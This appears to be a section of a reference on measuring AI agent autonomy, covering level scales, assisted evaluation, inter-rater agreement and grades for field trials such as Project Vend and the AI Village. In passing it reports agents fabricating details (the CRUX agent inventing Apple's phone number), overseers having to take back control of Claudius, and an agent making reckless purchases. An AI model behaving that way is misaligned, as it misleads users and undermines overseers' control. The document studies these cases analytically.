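If the rules allow approvals but forbid advice, a run with one approval and a run with 300 would both pass, even if the approver in the second run had rejected half the agent's ideas. A pass/fail rule can also separate runs that are nearly alike. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes two agents, one that earns revenue by itself and one that needs a user to click "approve". A safety rule about earning money unaided would classify only the first as dangerous, though in practice the risks are similar.

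A five-level scale has four boundaries, and each can separate similar runs or leave different ones grouped together, just as a pass mark can. Grading makes the groups smaller, which is an improvement, but a more modest one than the argument for grading implies.

There is also a good case for a single cutoff for autonomy, fixed in advance. It is easy to understand, and it suits the many decisions that are yes or no, such as whether a shop's owner leaves the agent alone over the weekend. It is also harder to reinterpret after the run. If the written rules let a person register the company and enter payments but do nothing else, an operator who sends the agent a helpful message has clearly broken them. With grades, the operator could look at the result first and then argue that the message only removed an obstacle.

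Most of this advantage comes from fixing the rule in advance, which an operator can also do with grades. The operator would publish the level definitions before the run and, if someone needs a yes or no, say which level counts as a pass. Readers who would have drawn the line elsewhere could still use the result.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without a user's involvement, and they name each level of autonomy after the user's role. The user is the person or other AI that made the original request.

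| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request or makes suggestions that await approval |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback, preferences and general direction while the agent leads |
| L4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck, needs credentials or wants approval for a consequential action |
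| L5 | Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

An "operator" on this scale is a user who directs the work, but the operator of a field trial may have any of its five roles.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent asked to write a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. At L3, the agent asks the user which literature to explore further. At L4, it chooses a format for the report and asks only for confirmation. At L5, it delivers the finished report. Because the model and tools are the same each time, Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before every step, and a program with few abilities can have high autonomy, such as one that does sums in the background all day without supervision.

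### Finding the least help that works

A capability benchmark can't measure autonomy in this sense. Most evaluations of agent autonomy still rely on such benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics. Feng and colleagues instead propose an "assisted evaluation" to find the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate, T.

1. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is L5.
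2. If it falls short, a standby user starts approving and rejecting its actions, as at L4, and records everything they do.
3. If that isn't enough, the user adds the kind of feedback an L3 user would give, and so on down the scale until the agent reaches T.
4. The evaluators read the records and assign the level that best describes the user's involvement in the successful round.

This can take five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluators expect and moving up or down from there.

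Suppose an agent orders stock for a bookstall. The evaluators give it 20 orders and set T at 80 per cent, so it needs 16 correct orders.

| Round | Help available | Correct orders | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | Approvals and rejections | 14 | 70% |
| 3 | Approvals, rejections and feedback | 17 | 85% |

The agent is L3. It would have been L4 if the evaluators had set T at 70 per cent, and at 90 per cent they would have had to continue to L2. A grade from this procedure therefore means little unless the evaluators also publish T.

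Luck also affects the grade. Suppose the agent's long-run success rates are exactly those in the table, and the evaluators repeat the whole procedure with new orders. The agent has a 5 per cent chance of getting at least 16 orders right alone, and a 24 per cent chance with approvals. Either result would end the evaluation early. The agent would receive the correct grade, L3, about 60 per cent of the time, a higher grade 28 per cent and a lower grade 12 per cent. With 100 orders per round, the grade would be correct about 92 per cent of the time.

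The procedure also assumes that more help leads to better results. It often does, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that users can introduce errors, and Wu and colleagues' GPT-4.1 agent did worse on airline tasks with a person than alone. Such an agent could drop to L1 without reaching T.

Nobody can run a shop or an App Store submission five times from the same starting point. One successful field run shows, luck aside, that the help people gave was enough, but not that the agent needed all of it. A person may have stepped in a minute before the agent would have solved the problem. A successful run at L3 is therefore evidence that the agent can work at L3 or above, but a failed run doesn't support that conclusion.

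### What other scales measure

Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, grade the work as well as the help. They generated almost 5,000 simulated workplace tasks from O*NET, a database of occupations and the work they involve, and had the language model Kimi-k2.5 attempt them alone. Another model scored each attempt from 1 to 5 for workflow completion, meaning whether the agent took the intended steps and passed the right information between them. The average was 4.08, but the agent made only about 60 per cent of the required tool calls correctly. It often planned correctly but got the details wrong, which neither a pass mark nor the completion score would show by itself.

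For about 3,200 further attempts, the researchers left important details out of the request and added a simulated user who could supply them. The judge gave one score for autonomy, meaning how far the agent finished without steering, and another for how well it asked about the missing details. The agents often finished independently after asking only some of the necessary questions, and Somerstep and colleagues suggest that the agents inferred the rest. But an agent can also finish independently by making things up, as the CRUX agent did with Apple's phone number. That may have happened here too, because the agents' tool calls were less accurate in these attempts and more of their claims were unsupported by what the tools had returned. Scoring the questions separately is a sensible precaution. Kimi also played the user and the tools, so the scores may not carry over to work with real colleagues.

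In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) judge an agent's autonomy from its code, without running it. Three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions open to the agent, the limits on its environment, the limits on how long its parts can keep interacting, how often it consults a person, and how much people can see. Seven of the ten got the highest autonomy rating for consultation, which means their agents never consult a person.

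This method is cheap and safe, and it would detect an approval step for purchases like the one in Project Vend. It would miss the employee's warning to Claudius about the onion law, because nothing in the code provides for that kind of help. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on what the approval is for.

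*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades chemistry agents by the feedback loop they can reliably complete without mandatory human intervention. An L1 agent assists people or follows a fixed workflow. An L2 agent proposes a molecule, tests it in software and revises it. An L3 agent does the same with physical experiments, and an L4 agent works on the scientific agenda. The word "mandatory" is useful because a chemist who volunteers unnecessary advice doesn't lower the agent's level. But the scale mixes independence with equipment, so an agent that never needs a person still can't reach L3 without a laboratory.

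Level names and numbers don't carry over from one scale to another. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at level 3. In a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* reproduces, the AI is the consultant at level 2. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research in mathematics and machine learning, the AI is a consultant at level 1. The phrase "a level 3 agent" is therefore ambiguous without the name of the scale.

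### Designed autonomy and autonomy in a run

The log of a run records what people did, which can differ from what the agent's design lets them do. If an approver clicks "yes" without reading, which Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping, an agent designed for L4 is in effect working at L5. People can also step in more than planned, as in the AI Village in September 2025, when Binksmith's reminders about the debates went beyond the team's own policy on stepping in.

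Feng and colleagues focus mainly on design. They suggest that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent will operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer who changed any of these would have to renew the certificate. Under this rule, nearly every improvement in Project Vend's second phase would have required a renewal.

A field trial needs two autonomy grades, one for the design and one for the run. The run grade is more useful for judging how much credit the agent deserves, and the design grade for deciding whether to install the same agent elsewhere, perhaps with less attentive staff.

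### Grades for four trials

The table shows what the public record contains about each kind of help. "None reported" means only that the published accounts mention none.

| Trial | Steering | Hints | Human proxies | Restarts | System changes | Curation | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, second phase | Several cases; no count | At least two, on legal points; no count | Stocking, deliveries and purchases; hours missing | None reported | Many; most dates missing | None reported | Every purchase; refusals missing |
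| AI Village, from September 2025 | One to four messages a week (June 2026 estimate) | Some in kickoff messages; no count | No list published | Pauses for repairs; number missing | Models added and removed; some other changes undated | None reported; the chat is public | For unsolicited messages; refusals missing |
| Truth Terminal | Through the choice of drafts | None reported | Ayrey controlled the wallet | None reported | One filter; date and function unclear | Yes; rejection rate missing | Some posts withheld; rule unknown |
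| CRUX app | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A fixed procedure helps turn this record into a level. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much AI autonomy software developers will accept, sorted their answers with yes-or-no tests, starting with the least autonomy and stopping at the first match. An ambiguous answer got a label between two neighbouring levels. The questions below apply the same idea to a field trial, using Feng and colleagues' levels, and the first "yes" gives the grade.

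1. Did a person direct the work, with the agent acting only on request? (L1)
2. Did a person take over part of the agent's work? (L2)
3. Did a person advise or redirect the agent when it could have carried on alone? (L3)
4. Did a person approve an action, supply credentials or get the agent going again after a stop? (L4)

If every answer is "no", the run is L5. Physical work that people do on the agent's instructions doesn't count, because counting it would make every shop L2, however good its agent's decisions were.

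The grades are this reference's own. None of the operators has assigned or endorsed them.

| Trial | Designed | Shown in the run | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, second phase | L4 for purchases; no published rule for the rest | L2 or L3 | How the overseers took control back after the naming vote |
| AI Village, from September 2025 | L4 under the 2025 policy; L3 by June 2026 | L3 overall, higher in some weeks | The number of messages for each goal |
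| Truth Terminal | No published rule | No grade for the posts; L1 for the wallet | The rejected drafts and the approval rule |
| CRUX app | L4 | L4 | The times of the five interventions, which probably wouldn't change the grade |

The CRUX grade is the most certain. Four of the five interventions removed an obstacle or gave a required approval, which is L4 help. The fifth, a hint about login details, is borderline because it was advice, but the agent had asked for it and couldn't keep checking Apple's decision without logging in.

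The Village gets L3 because its operators write to agents that have drifted off task but could easily keep going. One such message is enough for an L3, so a grade for the whole period reflects the weeks with the most help. The week of Opus 4.5's blog looks like L4, or L5 if nobody had to approve anything. The Village's data probably contain enough information to grade each goal separately.

In Project Vend, employees talked the agents out of the onion contract and the security job, so the grade can't be above L3. It could be lower, depending on how the overseers took back control after the naming vote. The grade is L3 if they only told Claudius it was wrong, but L2 if they changed its records or overruled it.

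Truth Terminal's posts could be anywhere from L1 to L4. If Ayrey picked every post from a set of drafts, the model made suggestions and he decided, as at L1. If the model posted by itself and he only withheld a few drafts, the posts could be L4. That range is too wide to be useful, so the table leaves them ungraded. The wallet is easier to grade because Ayrey said in October 2024 that he controlled it.

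### One grade or a profile

These grades miss how much autonomy varies between tasks. Claudius needed approval to buy things but could quote a customer a price without it, so its grade of L2 or L3 describes its pricing poorly. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and search, reports a similar spread in its developers' ratings of AI autonomy in their own work. On their five-level scale, running experiments and deploying the model reached L4, while designing its architecture and learning algorithms stayed around L2. They concluded that autonomy is better described task by task. The ratings are the developers' own opinions, but they had little reason to invent the differences between tasks.

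Averages have the same weakness. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on what AI companies should disclose about automating their research, warns that a company-wide share of AI-led tasks can conceal research that AI agents lead from start to finish. Suppose a company has four projects with four tasks each, and agents lead four of the 16 tasks. The share is 25 per cent whether agents lead one task in every project or all four in one project, but in the second case people lead no part of that project. The paper therefore asks companies to report levels of autonomy by type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

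*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which classifies AI-assisted research in information theory, treats solving a problem, checking the solution and writing it up as separate matters. This separation is useful in mathematics because an AI may solve a problem with little help and people may then check the proof thoroughly. A human-written explanation also doesn't guarantee that anyone checked every step.

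*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for a single framework instead of several overlapping ones, with six levels based on how much people intervene. It adds that the levels don't measure intelligence or scientific merit. A common scale would make trials easier to compare, and an operator can still produce a profile by using that scale to grade each task separately.

A profile takes longer to read than a single grade, and a company can quote only the best line in its press release. Operators could address this by choosing a rule for the headline grade before the run, such as using the lowest level on any consequential task. They would also have to list the consequential tasks in advance. Otherwise, they might decide afterward that a task with an embarrassing result was not consequential.

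Raters also disagree about grades. The usual measure is kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Cihon and colleagues' three raters had a kappa of 0.64 overall. It was 0.65 for how often an agent consults a person, but only 0.30 for what actions the agent can take, partly because developers had added tools of their own. Raters can therefore still disagree when they use a profile, but readers can see which parts of the assessment to trust.

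Raters agree more easily when a scale has fewer levels. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted reports of AI failures into low and high autonomy. Two of them rated a sample of 139 incidents and reached a kappa of 0.95. If the sample had the same mix of low and high as the full set, they disagreed about roughly three incidents. But "high" includes both cases where the user approves the plan beforehand and cases where the user sees only a summary afterwards. Wang and colleagues accept that using two levels hides differences that matter by their own argument. CRUX, Project Vend and the Village would probably all be "high" on this scale.

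Publishing a log of what people did is a better way to handle disagreement over grades. Two careful people can disagree about whether a message was L3 or L4, but they will probably agree that someone sent it at 14:05. Readers who dislike a grade can use the log to work out their own.

### Incident databases without autonomy levels

Grades could also help researchers compare failures, if incident records included them. Wang and colleagues drew 695 incidents from the two main public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. Neither database records the agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, or whether there was a checkpoint. The researchers had to work out each agent's autonomy from the linked news reports, based on the role people actually had when things went wrong. They rated autonomy as low in 453 incidents and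 high in 242.

In 60 of the incidents, people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it in time. Of these, 54 were at high autonomy, as one would expect of agents that act without waiting for a person. However, Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common such failures are in practice, since the databases contain only incidents that became public. The high-autonomy incidents also tend to be more recent, so the agents were more capable as well as more independent.

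One high-autonomy example is the vending machine that Claude ran for the Wall Street Journal, where the agent gave away stock and bought a live fish before the business went broke. The AIAAIC repository doesn't record whether a person had to approve the agent's purchases, so the decision to buy the fish may have been partly human.
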